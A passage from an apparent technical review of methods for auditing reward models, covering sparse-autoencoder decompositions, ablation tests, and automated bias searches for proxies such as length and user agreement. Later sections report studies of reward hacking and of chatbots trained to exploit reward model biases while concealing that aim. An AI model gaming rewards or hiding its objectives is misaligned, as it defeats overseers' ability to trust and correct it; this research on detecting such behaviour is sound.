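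**Suppressing activations without an SAE.** As a comparison, *SteerRM* subtracted the average difference in activations between the Markdown and plain versions from every response's activations. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. Skywork's easy accuracy dropped to 20.8% and its hard accuracy rose to 81.5%, so the edit reversed the preference for formatting instead of removing it. *SteerRM* concludes that effective debiasing requires sparse features.

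The comparison doesn't support such a strong claim. It subtracts the same vector from the activations for both responses to a prompt, whether or not they contain Markdown. If the later layers were linear, this wouldn't change the gap between the scores, so the damage must come from pushing the activations into a range where those layers work poorly. A fairer test would remove from each response only as much of the direction as it contains. Fein and colleagues also propose a simple intervention on trained reward models that doesn't use an SAE.

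*Debiasing Reward Models* intervenes on individual neurons, which also requires no SAE. It selects the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with five surface attributes and sets them to their median values. In one reward model, GRM, this reduced the share of pairs in which the model chose the longer response from 54.9% to 51.7%. In FsfairX, which already favoured longer responses more, the share barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.4%. The neurons most correlated with length in FsfairX therefore had almost no influence on its preference for length. The method edited far fewer neurons in FsfairX (0.085%, compared with 1.7% in GRM), so it may have missed the important ones.

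### From surprising features to edited text

*SteerRM* started with a possible proxy chosen in advance, whereas earlier work on a 7-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) had used SAE features to find possible proxies that nobody had specified. In that earlier work, the researchers trained SAEs on six layers and examined the 2,000 response pairs with the largest score gaps. One feature responded to the word "know" after "I don't". Removing this feature raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02 but didn't change the score of the other response in the pair, where the feature wasn't active.

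The researchers then tested their interpretations by writing new text. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. On several factual questions, telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong also raised the score. Ablating the features for these phrases removed only part of the increase, so other parts of the model also responded to the phrases. For features that seemed to respond to film titles and famous people, the researchers found no phrase that reliably changed the score.

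Web addresses lowered the score, possibly because they appeared more often in rejected responses in the training data. In HH-RLHF, 940 pairs had a web address only in the rejected response, compared with 199 that had one only in the chosen response.

Ablating all 32,000 features at each layer would have taken too long, so the researchers first estimated the effects with attribution patching and ablated only the top 300. For a change $\delta$ in an activation $a$, attribution patching multiplies $\delta$ by the slope of the score $r$ at that point:

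$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a r \cdot \delta$$

One pass backward through the model gives the slopes for every feature at once. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same throughout the change. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that most of the error comes from curvature in the rest of the network. They suggest checking the ratio

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

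where $H$ describes how the slope changes. When $\tilde R$ is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. Correcting for curvature in five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. Their experiments didn't cover SAE features, whose encoder adds curvature of its own, so an auditor should still ablate the features on the shortlist.

### A protocol with three tests

An auditor should report that a component drives the reward's response to an attribute only if three tests agree:

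1. **Association:** the component tracks the attribute within prompts, on data that the search didn't use.
2. **Ablation:** removing the whole component changes the score gaps between ordinary responses, by more than removing random groups of equally active features does.
3. **Matched pairs:** when two responses differ only in the attribute, removing the component changes the gap between their scores in the direction that the component predicts.

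Ablating the component by replacing it with its value from another response to the same prompt is safer than setting it to zero, because the replacement value occurs in real text. If the SAE sits just before the reward head, the ablation only repeats the calculation of the contributions, so the independent evidence comes from the matched pairs.

For the third test, let $G$ be the score of the version with more of the attribute minus the score of the version with less, and let $G_{\text{abl}}$ be the same gap after ablation. The component contributes $G - G_{\text{abl}}$ to the gap. In the worked example from the search, making a response one standard deviation longer raises its score by 0.2. With $c_1 + c_2$ ablated, the same change lowers the score by 0.8, so the component contributes 0.2 − (−0.8) = 1.0. An auditor who expected the gap to shrink towards zero would wrongly clear the component,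 because ablating it exposes the penalty in $c_3$.

The auditor should also run the ablation on pairs that differ only in correctness. If the reward gaps within these pairs also shrink, the component contains part of what the reward model is supposed to measure.

| Association | Ablation changes ordinary score gaps | Ablation changes matched-pair gaps | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The component drives the response to the attribute |
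| Yes | Yes | No | The component responds to something that usually accompanies the attribute, such as extra detail in long answers |
| Yes | No | No | Later layers ignore the component, or backups replace it |
| No | Yes | Yes | The edited text contains something unusual, such as a line stating a confidence score |

If ablation changes nothing, the auditor can look for backups using the method from Gong and colleagues. The auditor measures the effect of ablating each remaining feature twice, once in the intact model and once with the component already removed, and ranks the features by how much their effect grows. In GPT-2 small, this ranking identified the eight known backup heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The auditor should add any backups that also track the attribute to the component and repeat the three tests.

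## How a decomposition can miss or invent a proxy

All three tests start with a component that the search has returned, so they can't reveal a proxy that the decomposition failed to separate from everything else. A component that passes all three may also still have the wrong name.

### Proxies in the reconstruction error

An SAE's reconstruction error contains structure as well as noise. Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activations predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its size. The unpredictable part seems to contain fewer features that the SAE hasn't learned, so a missing proxy is more likely to be in the predictable part. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists several sources of error. Some structure in the activations doesn't suit a sparse dictionary,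 training fits the dictionary imperfectly, and "dead" features never activate, so they reconstruct nothing.

A decomposition is most likely to miss rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied widely, as they do in real models. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, and almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If few users in an SAE's training text suggest wrong answers, the SAE could easily miss a feature for agreeing with a mistake, even if its reconstruction scores are good.

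Matched pairs can reveal when an SAE misses part of a proxy. If two responses differ only in the suspect attribute and their scores are 0.8 apart, but the features account for only 0.2 of the 0.8, the SAE is missing most of the proxy. The auditor can then retrain the SAE on text where the attribute is common, or add a direction for the attribute to the dictionary by hand.

### Proxies split over many weak features

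The component search can add up weak features only if the auditor hasn't already discarded them. Results from Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that it is risky to shorten a list of 65,536 features by keeping only those that reappear in a second training run. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting weights, and counted how often each feature of one SAE had a close match in the others. Features that almost never reappeared were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that almost always did.

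The unstable features also tended to respond to surface properties of the text, such as punctuation, formatting and fragments of words. The word "substring" occurs in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Reward models learn many cues of this kind, so a list of stable features could leave out a formatting proxy.

Unstable features matter little for predicting the next word, but a reward head can still give them large weights, so an auditor should measure their influence on the score directly.

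An auditor can compare whole components instead of matching single features. The auditor runs the search with two SAEs, computes each component's total contribution for every response, and correlates the totals. Two dictionaries that divide the same length signal differently may share few features, but their totals will agree.

A signal spread across several directions also survives the removal of one. Fein and colleagues trained a classifier on a reward model's last activations to distinguish verbose from concise solutions, removed the direction the classifier used, and trained a new classifier on what remained. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, close to chance. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so the smaller model encodes length in more than one direction.

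### Features that mix a proxy with quality

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no training objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. Suppose that whenever a user in the SAE's training text suggests an answer, that answer is correct. Agreeing with the user then always coincides with being correct, and a single feature for both reconstructs the activations as well as two would. The single feature is also sparser, so training favours it. Ablating it would remove some of the reward for correct answers along with the reward for agreement.

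Fein and colleagues tested whether a single direction can separate a bias from the rest of the reward. They took the last-layer activations $h$ at the final token, averaged them over responses with the attribute (+) and without it (−), and scaled the difference to length 1:

$$p = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}, \qquad h_{\text{null}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The second formula projects the direction $p$ out of the activations. With a linear reward head $w$, this subtracts $(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$ from the score. The method therefore amounts to a decomposition with one named feature, and the projection removes that feature's contribution.

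For length, the two groups were verbose and concise versions of correct maths solutions. For hedging, they were the same answers with and without the hedging phrase. For agreement, the user suggested an answer, and the response either gave that answer or a different one. The table shows each measure before and after the matching projection. The last two columns are unweighted averages over the four question sets.

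| Reward model | Verbose correct answer beats incorrect | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges (points) | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
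| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 | 29% → 24% | 39% → 26% |

The length projection removed DeBERTa's preference for long solutions and almost all of its apparent accuracy on them. It also reduced the newer models' penalty for verbosity, while changing their accuracy on concise solutions by less than one point. On RewardBench 2, which was not used to find the direction, DeBERTa's correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The correlation rose slightly in the newer models, for example from 0.37 to 0.44 in AllenAI-Llama-8B, as expected from reducing a penalty on long answers.

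Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, although AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues also had each reward model choose the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems, using a length direction built for that task. The average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, with nearly all of the gain coming from DeBERTa.

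**Hedging and stated confidence.** The hedging penalty almost disappeared, revealing a useful difference in the scores that tracks the model's own accuracy. Where a reward model had ranked the plain answers correctly, it still usually scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one. Where it had ranked them wrongly, it now usually favoured the hedged version, in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

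Stated confidence was harder to separate. Fein and colleagues built directions for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" and removed them. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing them raised the correlation between the top-scoring label and the model's accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, and removing only half of each direction left the correlation unchanged. So the same attribute can be a separable bias in one reward model but mixed with useful information in another.

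**Agreement.** Wrong suggestions became less effective in 17 of the 20 combinations, and in all 17, right suggestions became less effective too. On average, the reward models followed wrong suggestions 38% of the time, down from 44%, and right ones 27%, down from 51%. On the maths questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse in both respects, following wrong suggestions 89% of the time, up from 76%, and right ones 28%, down from 96%.

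Part of this loss was unavoidable, because Fein and colleagues measured the effect of right suggestions on questions that the reward model got wrong without them. On those questions, the suggestion may be the model's only evidence for the right answer, so any edit that removes the influence of suggestions also removes that evidence. An ideal edit would reduce the weight of a suggestion only where the model has good evidence against it, but deleting a general agreement direction reduces the weight whether or not the model has such evidence.

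"Agreement" is therefore too broad an attribute to look for in a decomposition. It is better to look for agreement with a wrong suggestion on questions where the reward model would otherwise score the right answer highest.

### Why one failed direction doesn't rule out a richer decomposition

Fein and colleagues also found a second piece of evidence that agreement is hard to decompose. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish agreement with right suggestions from agreement with wrong ones, and the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the five reward models. These results count against any linear split of the last layer, including the direction they removed. They don't cover earlier layers or features that respond to combinations of signals. An SAE's encoder can learn such features because each feature activates only above a threshold.

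Research on chat models gives some reason to look in layers before the last. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared the directions for agreeing with correct claims and with incorrect claims in Qwen3-30B. The two were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, and almost perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). They partly realigned from layer 30. Adding either direction to the activations changed the matching behaviour and left the other nearly unchanged. If reward models follow the same pattern, the last layer is a poor place to separate the two kinds of agreement.

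In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) found the same kind of failure as Fein and colleagues in another chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Buchan had the user state opposite views on each topic, then steered the model by adding the average difference between disagreeing and agreeing activations at layer 8. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both views, but also by 14% for correct statements, such as that the Earth is round. The activations for the two kinds of agreement lay in largely different subspaces, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Most of the topics where the model had agreed with both views were matters of taste, such as tea or coffee, so the subspaces may differ partly because of subject matter.

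Neither study tested a reward model, so it is not yet known whether a richer decomposition can isolate wrongful agreement in one. Buchan's result is also a reason to include users who are right when ablating an agreement component. If all the users in the test are mistaken, any general loss of agreement will look like a success.

### Labels that don't fit the feature

A decomposition can also seem to contain a proxy that isn't there, and the simplest cause is a wrong label on a feature. Researchers usually score a label by having a second language model use it to predict which of 100 other texts activate the feature, then measuring the share of correct predictions.

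A high label score is weak evidence that the SAE has learned something real. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose feature directions had to stay within about 37° of random starting directions, and the labels scored 0.87 on average, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The 37° limit still left plenty of room to learn, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly 90° apart, so the similar scores are weaker evidence than they seem. But when they fixed the encoder at random values, so that chance largely determined which texts activated each feature, about 30% of the features still got labels scoring above 0.7.

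The scoring method can also give a wrong label a high score, because the texts that don't activate the feature are a random sample and few of them come close to activating it. For example, the SARM feature labelled "ethical considerations" may respond to a stock closing line instead. If most answers about ethics end with that line and few random texts mention ethics, the label will score well even if the feature responds only to the line.

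Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a harder test in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They take features that supposedly detect reasoning and insert words suspected of activating them into ordinary text, to see whether the words alone are enough. They also have a language model write texts that activate a feature but contain no reasoning, and paraphrase reasoning so that the feature no longer activates. They conclude that such features often respond to cues that merely accompany reasoning. An auditor could test a supposed hedging feature with a firm answer that quotes someone saying "I'm not sure" and a doubtful answer that uses none of the usual phrases. A real hedging feature should respond only to the second.

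A clear label is also poor evidence that a feature influences a model's output. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs for three language models and compared the SAEs' label scores with how well their features could steer the models' output. The rank correlation was only about 0.30, and it dropped to roughly zero when they kept just the features with the largest effect on the next word.

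### Features that track a confound

Even an accurate label can point to the wrong attribute if two attributes occur together in the data. Nagilla and colleagues looked for features of good reasoning by comparing high- and low-reward attempts, but the features they found mostly tracked whether the attempt was complete. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means perfectly distinct groups, the two groups scored 0.005 using all 16,384 features and 0.79 using a selected subset. The higher score is less impressive than it looks, because they chose the subset for its ability to separate those same attempts.

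They then ran controls that an auditor can copy. A generic SAE that was not trained on the reward data didn't separate the groups (0.012). A classifier given only an attempt's length, whether it closed its reasoning section and whether it boxed an answer reached an AUC of 0.70, though with an uncertainty of 0.20.

These controls show that the features don't prove there is a reasoning signal. But they don't establish that completeness explains everything. A classifier given only the words of an attempt still reached 0.83 after Nagilla and colleagues removed digits and answer cues, and some of that may reflect real differences in reasoning. The results also come from single runs of an SAE trained for only 500 steps.

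The same confound could lead an auditor to report a length proxy that doesn't exist. The high-reward attempts had a median length of 1,211 words, compared with 453 for the low-reward ones, so a search for length in this data might return a feature that tracks whether a solution is finished. Deleting that feature would remove the reward for finishing. An auditor can separate length from completion by repeating the search on finished solutions only, or by comparing short finished solutions with long unfinished ones.

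### Different training runs, different features

The feature an auditor names as the proxy also might not exist in another SAE. Besides finding the 30% overlap in Llama 3 8B, Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on a smaller model, Pythia-160M, and found that about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had high-scoring labels, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a convincing label doesn't guarantee that another SAE will contain the feature.

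An SAE can reconstruct its input well without learning the same features as an SAE trained on more data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with reference versions trained on 500 million tokens. For one common design on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the features closely matched, rising to 29% at 50 million tokens. Less closely matched features could have quite different descriptions. In one pair, the feature from the SAE trained on less text responded to medical topics, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

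Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicit reproducibility checks for any claim about individual features. Five SAEs are enough for a simple check. Suppose the auditor trusts a feature from one SAE only if it has a close match in at least three of the other four. A feature that reappears in 95% of runs passes 98.6% of the time, while one that reappears in 5% of runs passes about once in 2,000. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one data-centre graphics card per SAE, so five would take about 60 hours. If the features fail this check but the components' total contributions agree across the five SAEs, the auditor can still report the proxy but can't attribute it to particular features.

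### Benchmarks and random baselines

Standard benchmarks are a poor guide to which SAE to use. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six evaluations from SAEBench, the most widely used suite. The evaluation closest to a proxy audit, Spurious Correlation Removal, trains a classifier on data where two concepts always coincide, such as being a doctor and being male. It then ablates the SAE features for the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears.

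This test failed basic checks. On artificial data with known features, it gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When it ablated 500 features, better SAEs tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. On real activations, some scores fell as training went on. Chanin advises against using either this test or a related one, Targeted Probe Perturbation.

The most reliable test that Chanin found uses 113 datasets to measure how well a few SAE features can predict a concept. An older version with five datasets is much noisier. When it uses one feature per concept, a difference of less than about 0.035 between two single runs could be noise. Korznikov and colleagues used the older version and found scores of 0.72 for ordinary SAEs and 0.69 for their near-random ones, a difference below that threshold.

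An auditor can test the audit against a random baseline by repeating the component search with an SAE whose feature directions stay fixed at random values. Fully random directions are a fairer baseline than near-random ones, and they did noticeably worse in experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, explaining 58% of the variance compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. If the random SAE produces a component that is similarly associated with length and has similar influence on the reward, the original features and their labels add no evidence about how the reward model computes the reward. The reward may still depend on length, because random directions can also carry a length signal.

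## Does decomposition find more than outside testing?

Splitting a reward model into features requires access to its activations, a trained SAE and a good deal of checking, so an auditor needs a reason to prefer it to easier outside tests. Decomposition has four possible advantages, and the evidence differs for each: it might reveal proxies that nobody has named, expose proxies that cancel out in the score, need fewer examples, or locate the part of the model responsible for a proxy.

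The component search by Yeom and colleagues needs measurements of a suspect attribute as input, so it can't find a proxy that nobody already suspects. To find one through decomposition, an auditor has to rank features by their influence on the score and read the texts that activate them. With outside testing, the auditor can instead have a language model guess what the reward model favours, then test the guesses.

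### A language model that proposes biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automated this guessing in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. They compare pairs of responses that differ mainly in one attribute. The attribute counts as a bias if the reward model scores the version with it higher on average, but a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers that version less than half the time. The second condition excludes attributes that the reward model is right to favour, according to the judge.

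The search runs separately on each of 20 prompt topics, such as Python debugging or requests to confirm a conspiracy theory:

1. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. The instructions don't mention reward model biases, so that the model won't simply list the ones it has read about. Merging similar proposals leaves 64 candidates.
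3. Another model adds each candidate attribute to existing responses, changing as little else as possible. The reward model and the judge then compare the versions with and without it.
4. The search keeps the 16 candidates that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge. A language model writes four variations on each, and the testing starts again, for five rounds in total.
5. The search tests the last ten candidates on new prompts, with rewrites by three different models, and keeps those that pass a strict significance test.

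Wang and colleagues ran this on Skywork-V2-8B, the leaderboard-topping model that Fein and colleagues tested under the name Skywork-Llama-8B. A manual check left 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest discovery was that the reward model often gives higher scores to text with extra spaces between the words. The search reached it in stages:

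| Stage | Candidate attribute | Average change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

A typo that happened to appear in one of the sampled responses suggested the first candidate. This guess was wrong, since the reward model gave lower scores to responses with typos, and the search found this bias only because it kept varying the guess.

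On questions about invented events, the search produced one candidate bias, toward short quotations attributed to a named official with no source. Wang and colleagues suspected a more general bias toward specific, plausible and false details about the event, so they wrote that candidate themselves. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred the result in only 16% of comparisons.

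One experiment tested whether repeated rounds help by comparing three versions of the search, each with 320 candidates per topic. One version used five rounds, one used three, and one tested all 320 candidates at once and kept the best (a best-of-N search). The five-round version found the strongest and most varied biases, and the single-round version did worst. This is weak evidence, because each version ran only once and only six topics produced any biases that passed validation.

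They also planted biases to estimate what the search misses. They changed the scores of responses that opened with a word like "Sure", used section headings or contained lists, then added random noise. The language model still proposed the "Sure" opening when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. It may not have detected the bias, though, because it might list any prominent attribute whether or not it affects the score. Recall depended heavily on how common the attribute was, and was highest when many responses had it and many didn't. Each estimate comes from only ten trials, and all three planted attributes are ones a language model would readily think of.

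Outside search can also find biases that don't appear in the original responses, because it writes new text. The spacing bias is an example. None of the original responses contained triple spaces, so an SAE feature that detects them would never have been active, and the component search would have dropped it. Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may never learn a bias so far from its usual output.

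### Trained explanations and patterns written as code

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain differences in a reward model's scores. The language model reads two responses to a prompt and proposes behaviours that the reward model may have favoured in the higher-scoring one. To test a proposal, another model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the proposal is right, the first edit should raise that response's score and the second should lower the other's. Proposals that pass both tests become the preferred examples in further training.

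For the reward model FsfairX, this training raised the share of proposals that passed both tests from 32% to 48%. GPT-4o without training reached 36%. More than half of the proposals still failed at least one test after training, so an auditor should treat each explanation as a hypothesis.

He and colleagues used 50 response pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, to identify six potential biases: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. The last usefully complements the hedging tests, in which reward models penalised "I'm not entirely sure". A reward model might penalise vague doubt but reward a phrase like "80–90% confidence", and a single attribute called "confidence" would not distinguish the two.

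*UNMASK* has a language model write each suspected pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. It keeps patterns that predict the labels in one part of the data and again in another. The method rediscovered length and format effects in RewardBench 2, although these were not specified in advance. In the benchmark's Focus subset, responses with more than 300 words or more than three bullet points were more likely to be rejected (odds ratios 6.4 and 6.1). In the factuality subset, section headings were more common in chosen responses (odds ratio 2.8).

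These patterns describe the benchmark's labels, since this part of the study didn't test a reward model. The length effect in Focus is the opposite of the well-known bias towards long answers. Some of the patterns may not be spurious. For example, apologetic language had an odds ratio of 25.5 in favour of chosen responses in the safety part, where refusing is often right.

A separate experiment shows why an auditor has to test whether a model relies on such patterns. *UNMASK* found ten patterns in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, then edited them out of examples to see whether trained classifiers relied on them. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern had an odds ratio of 10 in the data but no reliable effect on either classifier. The method also can't find proxies that are hard to express as a text pattern, so it would probably miss most forms of agreement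 with the user.

### What sparse features add to the search

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at detecting or changing known ones. They point out that the best-known negative results all come from tasks that start with a named concept. On 113 classification tasks, for example, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the language model's own activations. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat SAEs at making a model write about a chosen subject.

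When the concept is unknown, an SAE gives researchers a long list of specific candidates to filter. In a study of news headlines and congressional speeches, hypotheses from an SAE were more often statistically significant than those from topic models, word patterns or a prompted language model. An unreliable feature also does less harm in discovery, because researchers can check the concept it suggests directly in the text and then ignore the feature.

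The argument is plausible, but some of its support comes from the same researchers, since Movva also led the headline study. Its closest application to reward models is *What's in My Human Feedback?*, which analyzed preference data and found the penalty for mentioning sustainability. Work on the reward models themselves has mostly used SAEs in the less promising way. *BiasReducer* and *SteerRM* both start with named attributes, and *SteerRM*'s comparison of SAE features with direct suppression concerns removing a known bias.

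*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest head-to-head comparison of discovery methods. It compares two ways of finding differences between pairs of chat models from their responses to 1,000 real user prompts. In one, a language model describes how each pair of responses differs, then groups the descriptions. In the other, a separate model with an SAE reads the responses, and researchers look for features that are active more often on one chat model's responses than on the other's. Both methods use only the responses, so the comparison tests SAE features as a way of describing text.

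The two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate on new prompts. The SAE method was better at identifying specific details, such as the characters that draw a Markdown table. But only the language-model method detected that fine-tuning had cut one model's average response from 496 tokens to 68. An SAE audit that relied on reading features could therefore miss length, the most familiar proxy. Neither method found that another model had been trained to assume its user was female, which seldom affected its responses. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation can't count real differences that both methods missed.

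The only evidence on reward models is a brief remark by Wang and colleagues. They looked for undesirable SAE features that raise the reward and found this "not as fruitful" as their outside search, though they still consider it worth pursuing. They give no figures. For unnamed proxies, the published results so far favour outside search.

### Proxies that cancel out

In theory, decomposition's advantage is clearest when the effects of different features cancel out. In the worked example, two of the reward's features together had an association of 0.40 with length, but the whole reward's association was only 0.01. An outside search that ranks attributes by their average effect on the score could easily discard length.

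Outside tests can still expose a masked proxy if the auditor varies the prompts or responses in the right way. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B favoured bold text but not lists on a broad mix of prompts. When the prompts were split by topic, it strongly favoured lists as well on how-to questions. Rewriting responses can also separate attributes. For example, adding words without adding paragraphs would reveal a length bonus that a paragraph penalty usually offsets.

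The auditor has to guess which topics or attributes to separate, but a good decomposition would show the bonus and the penalty as separate terms. No published study appears to have caught a masked proxy in a reward model this way, however. The closest result is the racial direction that Tripathy and Buckmann found in a language model's activations, but they were already looking for race, and their SAEs had no feature for it.

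### Auditing games with policies

Researchers have compared inside and outside methods more thoroughly on policies than on reward models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a chatbot to exploit a list of supposed reward model biases and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated it without knowing how it had been trained. Three found the hidden aim. The fourth, which did not, was the only team without access to the model's internals or training data. The result shows that access helped, but not how much of the benefit came from SAEs and how much from the data.

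Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B. They tried to get the finished model to reveal its aim indirectly, by having it write the user's next message and by having it continue a description of an assistant that behaves strangely. These methods had worked in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively, in the original study, but they almost never worked in the replication.

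An SAE gave a better clue. One of its 20 most active features fired when the model exploited biases as different as writing needless decimal places, recommending films and encouraging people to vote. Before the training, the same feature had responded mainly to technical and scientific text, so its usual label wouldn't have suggested reward model biases. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for and didn't run a new auditing game, so they can't say whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

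The outside methods failed only at getting the model to reveal its aim. Its behaviour was still visible, because training it to resist questioning didn't reduce how often it exploited the biases. An auditor could have noticed the film recommendations by comparing its answers with an ordinary chatbot's. A reward model returns only a number and can't be questioned about its aim, so this failure is little evidence against outside tests of reward models.

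A larger comparison favours outside methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 chat models to have hidden behaviours and gave an AI agent different sets of tools for investigating them. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each set. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools, which used a helper model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, while SAEs gave little benefit.

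Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent didn't use it, couldn't distinguish it from noise or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. An auditor faced with thousands of SAE features could have the same problems. But the ranking of tools may not carry over to reward models, because the most successful tools got the chat model to write revealing text, which a reward model can't do.

### Working back from a policy to its reward

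*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a reward without access to the original reward model. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so comparing a policy before and after training reveals the reward, up to its scale and a constant for each prompt. Beigi and colleagues train a new network to pick out the trained policy's response from a set that also includes four by the original policy, and use the network's scores as the reconstructed reward. For five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and true scores was between 0.81 and 0.89.

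They fit an SAE to the network's last activations $h$, using a training objective that would also help in an audit of an existing reward model:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\,(w^\top h-w^\top\hat h)^2$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $w$ is the reward head. The second term penalises reconstruction errors that change the score, so it directly reduces the part of the score that the reconstruction misses, where a proxy could go undetected.

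To find features linked to reward hacking (gaining a high score without the quality it should represent), they compare each feature's average contribution on known examples of hacking, $\bar H_i$, with its usual mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They flagged features that add to the reward on those examples and have $H_i$ above 2. For length bias, they found 22 such features and grouped them into elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding.

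In three settings, the flagged features' total contribution distinguished hacked responses from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the reward score alone and 0.58 to 0.79 for simple heuristics. The advantage over heuristics was smallest for length, where the AUC was 0.88 compared with 0.79.

The comparison is uneven because the decomposition used labelled examples of hacking and the other methods didn't. A text classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer baseline. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting these roughly 100 to 500 examples requires some idea of what the hacking looks like. The flagged features also belong to the reconstructed network, and the original reward model may calculate similar scores differently.

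### How many examples each method needs

For a named attribute, an outside test needs very little data. Suppose adding the attribute raises the score by half a standard deviation of the changes across pairs. About 25 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting this in a one-sided test at the 5% level. With many candidates, the Bonferroni correction raises the number:

| Candidates tested | Pairs needed for an effect of 0.5 standard deviations | Pairs needed for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations |
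|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 155 |
| 320 | 79 | 494 |
| 65,536 | 128 | 798 |

Testing 65,536 features instead of 320 attributes therefore takes only about 1.6 times as many pairs. Decomposition needs more data mainly because the auditor also has to choose weights for combinations of features, and because attributes overlap in ordinary responses. *SteerRM* needed 500 pairs for most of its reduction in format bias.

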